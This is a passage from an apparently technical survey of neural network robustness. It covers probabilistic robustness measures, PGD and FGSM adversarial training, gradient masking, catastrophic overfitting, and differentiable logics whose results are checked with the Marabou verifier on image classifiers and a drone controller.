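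Designers can instead build networks whose Lipschitz constants are small. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions special layers and modified training procedures for this purpose. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a penalty whenever the output changed by more than 10 times the change in the input. They then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images from each of two data sets. For 100% of the images in one set and 97% in the other, the verifier proved that the outputs moved by at most 10 when each pixel moved by up to 0.1, compared with 0.5% and 0% for networks trained without a penalty. The success is partly due to an easier target, since the Lipschitz condition used in training would have limited the movement to 1, and none of the images met it.

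### Training on random perturbations

Casadio and colleagues also tested data augmentation on pictures of clothing and German traffic signs. They added two perturbed copies of each training image, changing pixel values by up to 0.1, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Random copies raised accuracy on unperturbed clothing images from 88.2% to 88.6%, but the network did worse under attack than one trained without augmentation.

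Copies made with a single gradient step also reduced robustness, so randomness alone can't explain the result. On an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation did improve robustness, but less than training that searched for bad inputs. Two copies per image also cover very little of a region with 784 or more dimensions. When Casadio and colleagues tested their networks with random inputs, one robustness property held on 100% of them and another on over 98%, and they set the measure aside as deceptive.

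Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, made tolerance of rare failures an explicit goal. They choose a share ρ and ask for the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most that share of the region. On the spike network with ρ = 0.01, this number is 0.25 for the violation score, and with ρ = 0.02 it is 0, so the network counts as acceptable. Since this quantity is hard to optimise, they minimise an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average over the worst share ρ, which is 0.375 on the spike network for ρ = 0.01. It can be written as

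CVaR = min over α of [ α + (average of max(v − α, 0))/ρ ].

The algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts the threshold α by gradient steps, and then updates the weights using only the samples above α.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255. They measured the share of images that the network labelled correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. CVaR training reached 88.55%, adversarial training with PGD 82.32%, and ordinary training with random noise 79.19%. The paper claims a lead of more than six points over every rival, but its table shows a lead of 5.65 points over the best one. Under a PGD attack, the CVaR network's accuracy was 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for the adversarially trained network. On MNIST, the corresponding accuracies were 26.03% and 94.45%.

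The measurement also relies on sampling, so it can miss failures. If the test draws 100 perturbations per image, as Robey and colleagues did for average accuracy, and allows at most 1% of them to fail, an image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of passing.

They also proved that for some classes of models, tolerating rare failures takes no more training examples than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness takes many more. This advantage does not hold for every relaxation of the worst-case loss. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) shows that finite VC dimension (a measure of a class's flexibility), which is enough for ordinary learning, is not enough for one existing relaxation if the learner must choose a model from the class.

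*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven data sets. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified under uniform noise of up to the given size. AutoAttack is a strong combination of attacks, and its column covers all test images, not just the correctly classified ones. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the counterexample with the largest failing neighbourhood around it.

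| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves robustness to noise as a side effect, and suggest that separate methods for noise may have little practical use. That conclusion depends on leaving misclassified images out of the noise figures. If every input in the region must get the right label, those images are failures. Multiplying the noise figures by clean accuracy to include them gives about 93% for noise training and about 84% for PGD training with noise up to 0.03. With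 noise up to 0.12, the order reverses, with 66% for noise training and 80% for PGD training.

The same correction reveals a conflict with the 2022 results. On the 99% measure, noise training scores about 89% in PRBench and CVaR about 83%, while Robey and colleagues found CVaR well ahead. PGD scores 82% in both sets of results, so the correction is probably sound. Differences in tuning could explain the conflict, but it looks doubtful that CVaR has an advantage over plain noise, which trains in a twentieth of the time.

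In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) also use gradients to train for robustness to noise. They generate training inputs by mixing gradient steps with random noise, and give slightly less weight to the inputs with the highest losses. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robustness to noise at their largest scale, 0.2, rose from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. They credit the weighting with part of the gain. But at their example setting, two inputs whose losses differ by 5 get weights that differ by only 0.5%, so the way they generate inputs probably matters more.

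### Random failures and chosen failures

Sampling has practical advantages over the other methods. It needs no gradient with respect to the input, so it works when part of the system is a simulator or a program that can be run but not differentiated. The samples can be evaluated in parallel. Sampling also scales to networks that no verifier can handle. This is one reason *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) proposes estimating the probability of a violation instead of deciding whether one exists.

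A probability is also the right quantity when inputs vary randomly and the application can tolerate some failures. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) calls for training methods that target this probability directly. Whether a given ε is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. At ε = 0.0001, a controller that receives an independent random input every second would fail up to about nine times a day on average.

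The calculation assumes that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Sensor noise may roughly meet this assumption if engineers have measured it well. A controller's own actions, however, can repeatedly lead it into a corner of the box that uniform sampling rarely reaches. An attacker chooses the input, so after finding a failure that fills 3 billionths of the region, the attacker can trigger it on every attempt.

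## Gradient search for counterexamples

Gradient search uses the slope of the violation score, which random sampling does not. One backward pass computes the slope for every input coordinate, and the search changes the input in the direction that raises the score. The advantage over sampling can be very large when there are many inputs. Suppose the score is the sum of 784 coordinates, each between −1 and 1. A random input scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, but one large step along the slope raises every coordinate to 1 and reaches the maximum score of 784. Real networks are not linear, but the same effect probably explains much of the gap that Flinkow and colleagues found on MNIST between constraint satisfaction on random samples and under attack.

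### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, one training update works like this:

1. Draw a starting point x at random from the box.
2. Compute the gradient of v with respect to x, and move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises v: x ← x + α·sign(∇v(x)).
3. Clip each coordinate to its limits lᵢ and uᵢ.
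4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken K steps, keeping the best point so far.
5. Repeat the whole search from r random starts and keep the input x̂ with the highest score.
6. Hold x̂ fixed and update the weights to lower the loss there, as if x̂ were an ordinary training example.

The sign in step 2 keeps the direction of the slope but discards its size, which makes α easier to choose. If the score were linear, this would also be the best move that changes each coordinate by at most α. In a box like ACAS Xu's, which mixes feet with angles, α has to scale with the width of each coordinate. The word "descent" in the method's name is a little unfortunate, since the search increases the score. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and uses "gradient ascent" instead.

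*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual method for training robust image classifiers. On MNIST, the paper used 40 steps of size 0.01 and let each pixel change by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it used 7 steps of size 2 and let each pixel change by up to 8, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Gradient searches for counterexamples commonly maximize the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right label. This can lead the search to the wrong point. Cevher gives an example with four labels, of which the first is right. At one input the probabilities are 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, so the network is wrong. At another they are 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is right. The cross-entropy is about 0.71 at the first input and 1.35 at the second, so a search for the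 highest loss would pick the second, which is not a counterexample. The violation score, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right label, is higher at the first input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version. It usually starts at the training image and moves every pixel by the full ε. It finds the exact maximum if the score is linear across the region. AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes the need to choose a step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. It also adds momentum, so each move carries over part of the previous one. AutoAttack, the test suite from the previous section, combines two versions of AutoPGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

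Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass. If that pair is one unit of computation, ordinary training takes one unit per example, and a search with K steps and r restarts adds about K·r more. FGSM training takes 2 units per example, and the CIFAR-10 and MNIST settings above take 8 and 41. Mądry and colleagues left out restarts during training because each example gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also left out restarts to limit the computation needed for training.

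### When a search finds the failure

The spike network is a bad case for gradient search. A search that starts on a flat part has no slope to follow and never moves. With small steps and the unclipped score, a start succeeds only inside (0.50, 0.54), which is 4% of the region. Ten restarts therefore succeed with probability 34%, and a 95% chance takes 74 restarts. (Clipping the score, as many logical losses do, halves the target because it removes the slope wherever the property holds.)

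Random sampling needed 149 forward passes for the same 95% chance. With 20 steps per start, 74 restarts use up to 1,480 units of compute, so sampling takes less compute here unless the program abandons each start that has no slope. AutoPGD would not help, since it also needs a slope to follow. Long steps can fail even from a good start, because a step of 0.1 jumps from the spike to the flat part. Steps of 0.001 end up within 0.001 of the peak, where the score is at least 0.45.

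A counterexample proves that the property fails, but the property may still fail even if the search finds none. The sampling bound from the previous section applies only to starting points. If searches from 74 random starting points find no counterexample, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of starting points lead this search to one.

### Updating the weights at the point found

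The location of the worst input depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that step 6 may hold x̂ fixed. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Let g(θ, x) be the loss at input x with weights θ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over a closed and bounded region. Suppose that g is differentiable in θ for every x, and that this gradient is continuous in θ and x together. If the weights move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

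φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers x* of h·∇θ g(θ, x*).

If there is only one maximiser x*, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at x* with respect to the weights. A small change in the weights may shift x* slightly, but near a maximum that shift hardly changes the loss. Training can therefore treat x* as fixed when computing the gradient.

ReLU networks break the first condition because a ReLU has a kink at 0, and a maximum often lies exactly on a kink. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never land on a kink because the kinks have measure zero, but that argument works for random inputs, not for maxima. On the spike network, the peak at x = 0.52 is the point where the second unit switches on. If b₁ and b₂ are small changes to the biases of the first two units, the worst-case violation is 0.5 + b₁ − b₂, with gradient (1, −1). A search that stops just left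 of the peak gives (1, 0) instead, and one that stops just right of it gives (1, −2). A step against either of these incorrect gradients still lowers the peak.

Gradient steps can also fail when several inputs tie as maximisers. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss φ, provided that gradient is nonzero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) that this is false, because such a step can raise φ at any learning rate. Mądry and colleagues had shown that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concluded that it must fall when they move the other way. With several maximisers, it can rise in both directions. Cevher's example is the maximum of θx over x in [−1, 1], which equals |θ|. At θ = 0 every x is a maximiser, and the gradient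 at x = 1 is 1. A step against that gradient makes θ negative, which increases |θ|.

In that example no direction would have helped, but a search can also miss a direction that would. Suppose two inputs tie for the worst loss, and their gradients with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step of size η against the first gradient changes the weights by (−2η, −η), which raises the loss at the second input by η. Lowering only the second weight would have improved both. Latorre and colleagues propose using several maximisers to find such a direction. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But they report that PGD does better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the values inside a network, and that current theory does not explain why. One possible reason is that the next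 search can find whichever input has become worse, so a later step can correct the increase in loss.

Danskin's theorem concerns global maxima, but a search may stop at a local one. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller part of the region, so the theorem applies to that part. This supports the claim that the update reduces the loss around the counterexample found, but the loss at a higher peak elsewhere could stay the same or increase. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading when the search ends far below the maximum. On the spike network, a search that ends at x = 0.3 gives a gradient of 0 for every weight, because all three units are off.

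Some work has tried to extend the theory to imperfect searches. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem with approximate maximisers, but still assumes a continuously differentiable function. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) guarantees that training converges if the search meets a condition called FOSC and the loss satisfies several assumptions. FOSC is the largest value of (x − x̂)·∇g(x̂) over the region, where the gradient is taken with respect to the input. This is the most the loss could still rise if its slope stayed the same. A small FOSC shows that the search has little slope left to follow, but doesn't show that the search succeeded. For example, FOSC is exactly 0 at x = 0.3 on the spike network.

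### Gradient masking

When a search replaces the maximum, training can lower the loss either by reducing the worst-case violation or by changing the network so that the search no longer finds that violation. The second outcome, called gradient masking, makes the network hard to attack without making it robust. Attacked satisfaction, the share of regions where the search finds no counterexample, then rises while the share of regions that are actually safe stays low.

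Ordinary rounding can cause masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on ballots and found that their gradients vanished during attacks. The networks often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The computed gradient can then be 0 in every pixel, so a signed step leaves the image unchanged. The paper fixed this by attacking a modified version of a loss based on differences between the raw output scores, which do not saturate in this way.

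In the same study, AutoPGD behaved erratically on a third network as the allowed perturbation grew. The worst-case violation cannot fall when the region grows, so if an attack finds smaller violations in a larger region, the search is failing.

Researchers can also check for masking by replacing a gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for one compression model in a study of defences that compress an image before classifying it. The attack worked about as well as before, so the real gradient had helped it little, and the paper attributes the apparent robustness to masking. Another check is to craft counterexamples on a second network and try them on the first. If these transferred attacks do better than attacks that use the first network's own gradients, those gradients are probably misleading. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applied this check to an object detector and concluded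 that masking was unlikely, because transferred attacks had almost no effect while direct ones had a large effect.

None of these checks can rule out masking. The spike network would pass the transfer test if the second network had no spike in the same place. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, describes the problem as still evolving and finds no single procedure that covers fixed, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. It also reports that Li and colleagues traced inflated results for TRADES, another adversarial training method, to masking caused by particular settings. They proposed FOSC as a diagnostic, which can reveal a search that stopped too early but would not detect a flat score.

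### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is especially prone to masking because FGSM tests a single point at the full distance ε. A network can classify that point correctly and still misclassify points closer to the original image. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that a wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM inputs classified 90.3% of unmodified images correctly and 95.1% of images under FGSM, but 0.0% under PGD. Its higher accuracy under FGSM than on unmodified images suggests that it had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation.

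Later researchers found that this often happens suddenly, partway through a run that had been going well, and named it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Measured with a three-step attack, robust accuracy rose to 86%, so monitoring training with that attack would have missed the collapse.

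Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to regain robustness. This is a better explanation for why a network does not recover than for why the collapse begins.

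Other recent work looks for the cause in the inputs or in what the network has learned:

- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few FGSM steps lower the loss instead of raising it, and that such examples appear before the collapse.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the collapsed network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share.
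- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that makes a network respond in a particular way.

These accounts are compatible, since the network could learn a trigger, lose shared features and drift in weight space all at once.

The remedies have a mixed record. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a random start before the FGSM step can prevent the collapse. In the benchmark results Pan reports, this method reaches 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. Penalising the abnormal loss-lowering examples reaches 47.38% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where the standard deviation is 11.65 points. That spread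 suggests that some runs collapsed, although according to the 2025 study the penalty can effectively eliminate the problem.

Pan's remedy measures robustness to PGD on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if robustness drops more than 8 points below its best value. It also uses a loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Hours per run |
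|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | about 2 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | not given |
| Pan's one-step method | 50.45% | 1.05 |

None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but he points out that this is consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. Only one of the runs used the reset, so there is little direct evidence that it rescues training. That run finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later and the same run ended at 7.94%. Resetting also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. In one case, robustness stayed high on held-out images but disappeared on the test set, which a reset based on held-out images could not have caught. One-step training can now match PGD with about half the compute, but confirming that a particular run has worked requires testing it with a stronger attack on fresh data.

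### How close strong attacks come to the maximum

Defenders of gradient search reply that image classifiers are nothing like the spike network, and that a strong attack usually comes close to the true maximum. The classic evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

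They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist. If fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to a peak, 100,000 restarts have at least a 5% chance of missing it. Similar losses also mean many near-ties, where an update at one point can make another worse.

Their accuracy figures fit the conjecture less well. The table shows a single PGD-trained MNIST network under increasingly expensive attacks.

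| Attack | Units per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points more than a single 40-step search did, and the table shows no sign that accuracy had stopped falling.

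Attacks have since become more consistent. On Pan's networks, adding the other two attacks in AutoAttack to the two versions of AutoPGD changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points. For PGD training with averaged weights, a separate suite that relaxes the limits of the region during the search gave an accuracy of 50.51%, compared with 50.49% for AutoAttack. The two suites agree less on badly trained networks. For one unstable method on CIFAR-100, one suite gave 17.66% and the other 14.41%, so the suite with the higher figure missed failures on at least 3% of the test inputs.

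Agreement between attacks is reassuring, but they may all miss the same counterexamples. In each region where an attack found nothing, a complete verifier could either find a counterexample or prove that none exists, but this is rarely practical for the networks in question. De Palma writes that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms. Strong attacks may well estimate robustness almost correctly on image classifiers, but the evidence for this comes largely from comparing attacks with each other.

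## How networks trained on counterexamples fare under proof

Thomas Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on counterexamples and kept them small enough for a complete verifier to check. The properties they check are logical formulas, so they must convert each formula into a score before they can use gradient search.

### From a formula to a score

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) scores a ≤ b as max(a − b, 0), adds the losses of conditions joined by "and", and multiplies those joined by "or". It rewrites "not (a ≤ b)" as b < a, and "A implies B" as "not A, or B", so it needs no separate rule for "not".

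Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, work through the property 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10. It combines 5 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 10, so the loss is

max(5 − f(x), 0) + max(f(x) − 10, 0).

The loss is 2 when the output is 3, 0 when it is 7, and 2 when it is 12. PGD changes the input x to raise the loss, so it pushes an output of 3 further down and an output of 12 further up.

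Under DL2's product rule, the size of the loss depends heavily on the scale of the network's outputs. One ACAS Xu property requires "clear of conflict" to score below at least one of the other four advisories. If it scores above all four, the loss is the product of the four gaps. Gaps of 0.1 give a loss of 0.0001, while gaps of 10 give 10,000.

### What clipping hides from the search

When the network outputs 7, the loss for the constraint 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10 and its gradient are both 0. PGD therefore has no direction to follow, even if a nearby input produces an output of 12.

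On the spike network, the DL2 loss has a nonzero gradient only in the 2% of the region where the property fails, so a search can move only if it starts at a counterexample. It can then climb to the peak and give training a worse counterexample, but it finds failures no more often than random sampling does.

Flinkow and Monahan propose replacing max(a − b, 0) with softplus, log(1 + e^(a − b)), whose slope is never zero. At x = 0.505, where the output is 0.25 and the property holds, the DL2 loss has a slope of 0 and the softplus loss has a slope of about 22, so a search using softplus moves towards the failure. This doubles the share of useful starting points to 4%. Softplus can't help on the other 96% of the region, where the output is flat. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so for a single comparison softplus leads to the same search as the unclipped violation score.

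This example probably understates the benefit of an unclipped score for real networks. An image classifier's outputs have a nonzero gradient almost everywhere, so an unclipped score gives the search a direction from nearly any starting point. A clipped score is flat wherever the property holds, so a search that starts there stalls. As training makes failures rarer, more searches stall this way, and attacked satisfaction rises partly because the attack has become weaker.

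Softplus never reaches 0 and is still 0.69 at the limit itself, so training keeps pushing for a wider margin even after the property holds. The clipped violation was meant to prevent this.

### Training on boxes

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow and colleagues combined these losses with input regions that can be any box. An engineer writes the input condition as limits on individual coordinates. Joining two such conditions with "and" intersects their boxes, which gives another box. The formal definition also allows "or" and "not", but unions and complements of boxes usually aren't boxes. The program stores lower and upper limits for every coordinate with each training example. A modified AutoPGD searches within those limits, and the GradNorm algorithm adjusts the balance between the prediction loss and the logical loss during training.

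On MNIST, training with DL2 raised attacked satisfaction, but accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a loss based on fuzzy logic, in which truth values run from 0 to 1, gave almost the same attacked satisfaction (92.18%, against 92.38% for DL2), but accuracy fell to 86.27%.

The other experiment used the gliding drone. Its controller takes six inputs describing the drone's speed, pitch and position, and outputs a position for the drone's centre of mass. The drone should descend along a straight line. Flinkow and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four properties, with 50 search steps and 80 restarts. The table compares ordinary training with DL2. Its last column gives the ratio of the prediction error after DL2 training to the error after ordinary training.

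| Property | Sampled satisfaction, ordinary → DL2 | Attacked satisfaction, ordinary → DL2 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 96.88% → 100% | 34.38% → 98.44% | 1.8 |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: moderate output | 23.44% → 100% | 0% → 95.31% | 2.9 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down: pitch up | 0% → 100% | 0% → 95.31% | 3.4 |
| Close to the line: output changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input | 57.81% → 100% | 0% → 71.88% | 5.1 |

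The allowed outputs span only 0.012, from 0.181 to 0.193. The error is 3% of that span after ordinary training and 15% after training on the last property. The paper does not report a flight simulation to test whether the drone can still follow its line with the larger error.

The drone satisfaction figures are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test used 64 regions. If so, a single region changes a result by 1.6 percentage points. For MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues used the test set to choose which of the last ten epochs to report, so those figures are slightly optimistic. They ran no verifier in either experiment, and they write that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees.

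### Comparing the logics

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, had tested DL2 against seven fuzzy logics. They gave all the fuzzy logics the same rule for comparisons, in which the truth value of a ≤ b is

1 − max(a − b, 0)/(|a| + |b|).

This rule measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers, so 21 ≤ 20 is as false as 21,000 ≤ 20,000. In DL2, the second violation is a thousand times larger. Both rules set the violation to zero when the inequality holds.

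No logic did best on every property. On the property that small changes to an MNIST image should barely change the outputs, fuzzy logic reached 93.47% attacked satisfaction with 91.02% accuracy, and DL2 reached 80.82% with 92.97% accuracy. On a property about groups of German traffic signs, every logic improved on the 63.61% of ordinary training. DL2 reached 88.61%, and Łukasiewicz logic did best with 94.21%. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan describe a preliminary version of the traffic-sign experiment in which Łukasiewicz logic did worst of the five logics. In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues still considered it unclear which logic suits training best.

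Theoretical work had favoured logics with shadow-lifting, meaning that making one part of an "and" truer always makes the whole truer. The minimum in Gödel logic lacks this property. Yet the only fuzzy "and" that has it did not perform best on the traffic signs. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan conclude that strong gradients matter more than such theoretical properties.

Implications caused a different problem, because high satisfaction of an "if … then" property can mean that the network has learned to avoid the "if" part. One property for CIFAR-10 requires that if a network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.1, it must give "dog" at least as high a probability as "frog". Nine similar rules cover the other classes. A network can satisfy the "cat" rule by always giving "cat" a probability below 0.1, even for pictures of cats. Training with Łukasiewicz logic raised satisfaction under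 attack from 36.96% to 97.07%, but accuracy fell from 62.83% to 18.66%. DL2 reached only 61.69% satisfaction but kept an accuracy of 65.54%.

### A first test with a verifier

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan also ran the verifier Marabou on three MNIST networks to check whether the raw score of the correct digit stays at 3 or above when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. To make verification feasible, they used networks with two small convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 16 units. Marabou had 30 seconds for each of 500 test images.

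The published percentages exclude images on which Marabou timed out, which raises DL2's verified satisfaction from 14.6% to 20.51%. The table below counts all 500 images.

| Training | Attacked satisfaction | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.68% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DL2 | 100% | 14.6% | 56.6% | 28.8% |
| Fuzzy logic | 100% | 5.4% | 53.2% | 41.4% |

The attack found no counterexample in the test set for the network trained with DL2, but Marabou found one for 283 of the 500 images. Even if the property held for every undecided image, the network would satisfy it in only 43.4% of the regions.

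The row for ordinary training is the most revealing. Marabou found a counterexample for every image, while the attack found none for about four images in five. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan explain the high attacked figure by saying that the property is easy to satisfy, since a network can simply give every digit a high score. But this network did not satisfy it for any of the 500 images, so the attack must have missed the failures. Clipping is a likely reason, because a clipped score gives no slope wherever the correct digit already scores above 3. (The stated region does not limit pixels to valid values, so some of Marabou's counterexamples may not be valid images. An attack on the same region could have used them too.)

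The paper's more general explanation, that poor attack settings can inflate attacked satisfaction, is sounder. The paper adds that training on PGD's counterexamples would give no guarantee even if the search were perfect. Its verification section wrongly says that this training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The training minimises a lower bound, as the paper's later discussion and *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* both state.

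Training with logic did help on smaller regions. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2, half the distance used in training, Marabou proved the property for 384 of the 500 images after training with DL2 and for 3 after ordinary training.

### A logic without clipping

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested a logic designed to keep its slopes. In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), a ≤ b becomes a − b, with no clipping and no softplus. Negative values mean that the comparison holds. "A and B" becomes the log-sum-exp soft maximum of the two values a and b, in its plain-sum form,

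(1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

and "or" becomes the corresponding soft minimum. The number p, called the hardness, plays the part of the sharpness β.

In the earlier example, 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10, an output of 7 gives the two comparisons values of −2 and −3. With p = 1, the soft maximum is log(e^(−2) + e^(−3)), or about −1.69. Its slope with respect to the output is about −0.46, so a search for a counterexample lowers the output towards 5, the nearer limit. The DL2 loss has zero slope at this output, so the same search has no direction to follow.

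For the property that the correct label has the highest score, the formula compares the correct label's score y_c with every score yᵢ, including itself. With p = 1, the result is log Σ exp(yᵢ − y_c), which is the cross-entropy loss, so training on this property with QLL is ordinary adversarial training combined with a loss on the unmodified images. The experiments use p = 5 for this property, which gives a sharper version of the same loss. Their baseline uses no adversarial training, so they do not show whether QLL does better here than standard PGD training.

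Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used MNIST, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and 340 photographs of dice they had taken themselves. They trained each network with five random seeds and again gave Marabou 30 seconds per image. They also attacked most networks twice, once with the loss used in training and once with a QLL loss. The table shows averages over the seeds. The "disproved" column is 100% minus the proved and undecided shares.

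| Property | Training | Attacked, own loss | Attacked, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing scores above footwear, or the reverse | Ordinary | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% |
| | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| | QLL, p = 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Correct digit's score is at least 0.7 | DL2 | 100% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% | 46.6% |
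| | QLL, p = 5 | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Correct digit scores highest | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| | DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Never two opposite faces of a die | DL2 | 95.9% | 65.0% | 13.5% | 4.4% | 82.1% |
| | QLL, p = 2 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 82.9% | 1.2% | 15.9% |

The first property requires the correct label for a picture of clothing to score at least as high as every kind of footwear, and vice versa. The paper's introduction gives QLL's verified satisfaction of this property as 97.4%, while its main results table gives 87.2%. Both are averages from the same set of experiments, but the introduction uses p = 1 and the table uses p = 5. Choosing p after seeing the test results favours QLL slightly but does not change the comparison with DL2, since all four values of p tested gave at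 least 87.2%.

Pictures of trousers and bags probably raise every verified figure for this property. The formula groups five kinds of clothing and three kinds of footwear but leaves out trousers and bags, so those pictures satisfy it automatically. They make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST. This would explain why ordinary training scored exactly 19.0% with every seed. If 19 of every 100 test pictures are trousers or bags, DL2's verified satisfaction on the rest is about 15%, and QLL's is about 97% with p = 1 and 84% with p = 5.

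### Why attacked and verified satisfaction differ

For the DL2 networks on clothing and footwear, attacked satisfaction exceeds verified satisfaction by almost 69 points. In some of the regions behind this gap, the property may fail, either where a better attack would have found the failure or where even a good attack would miss it. In others, the property may hold, but Marabou timed out before proving it.

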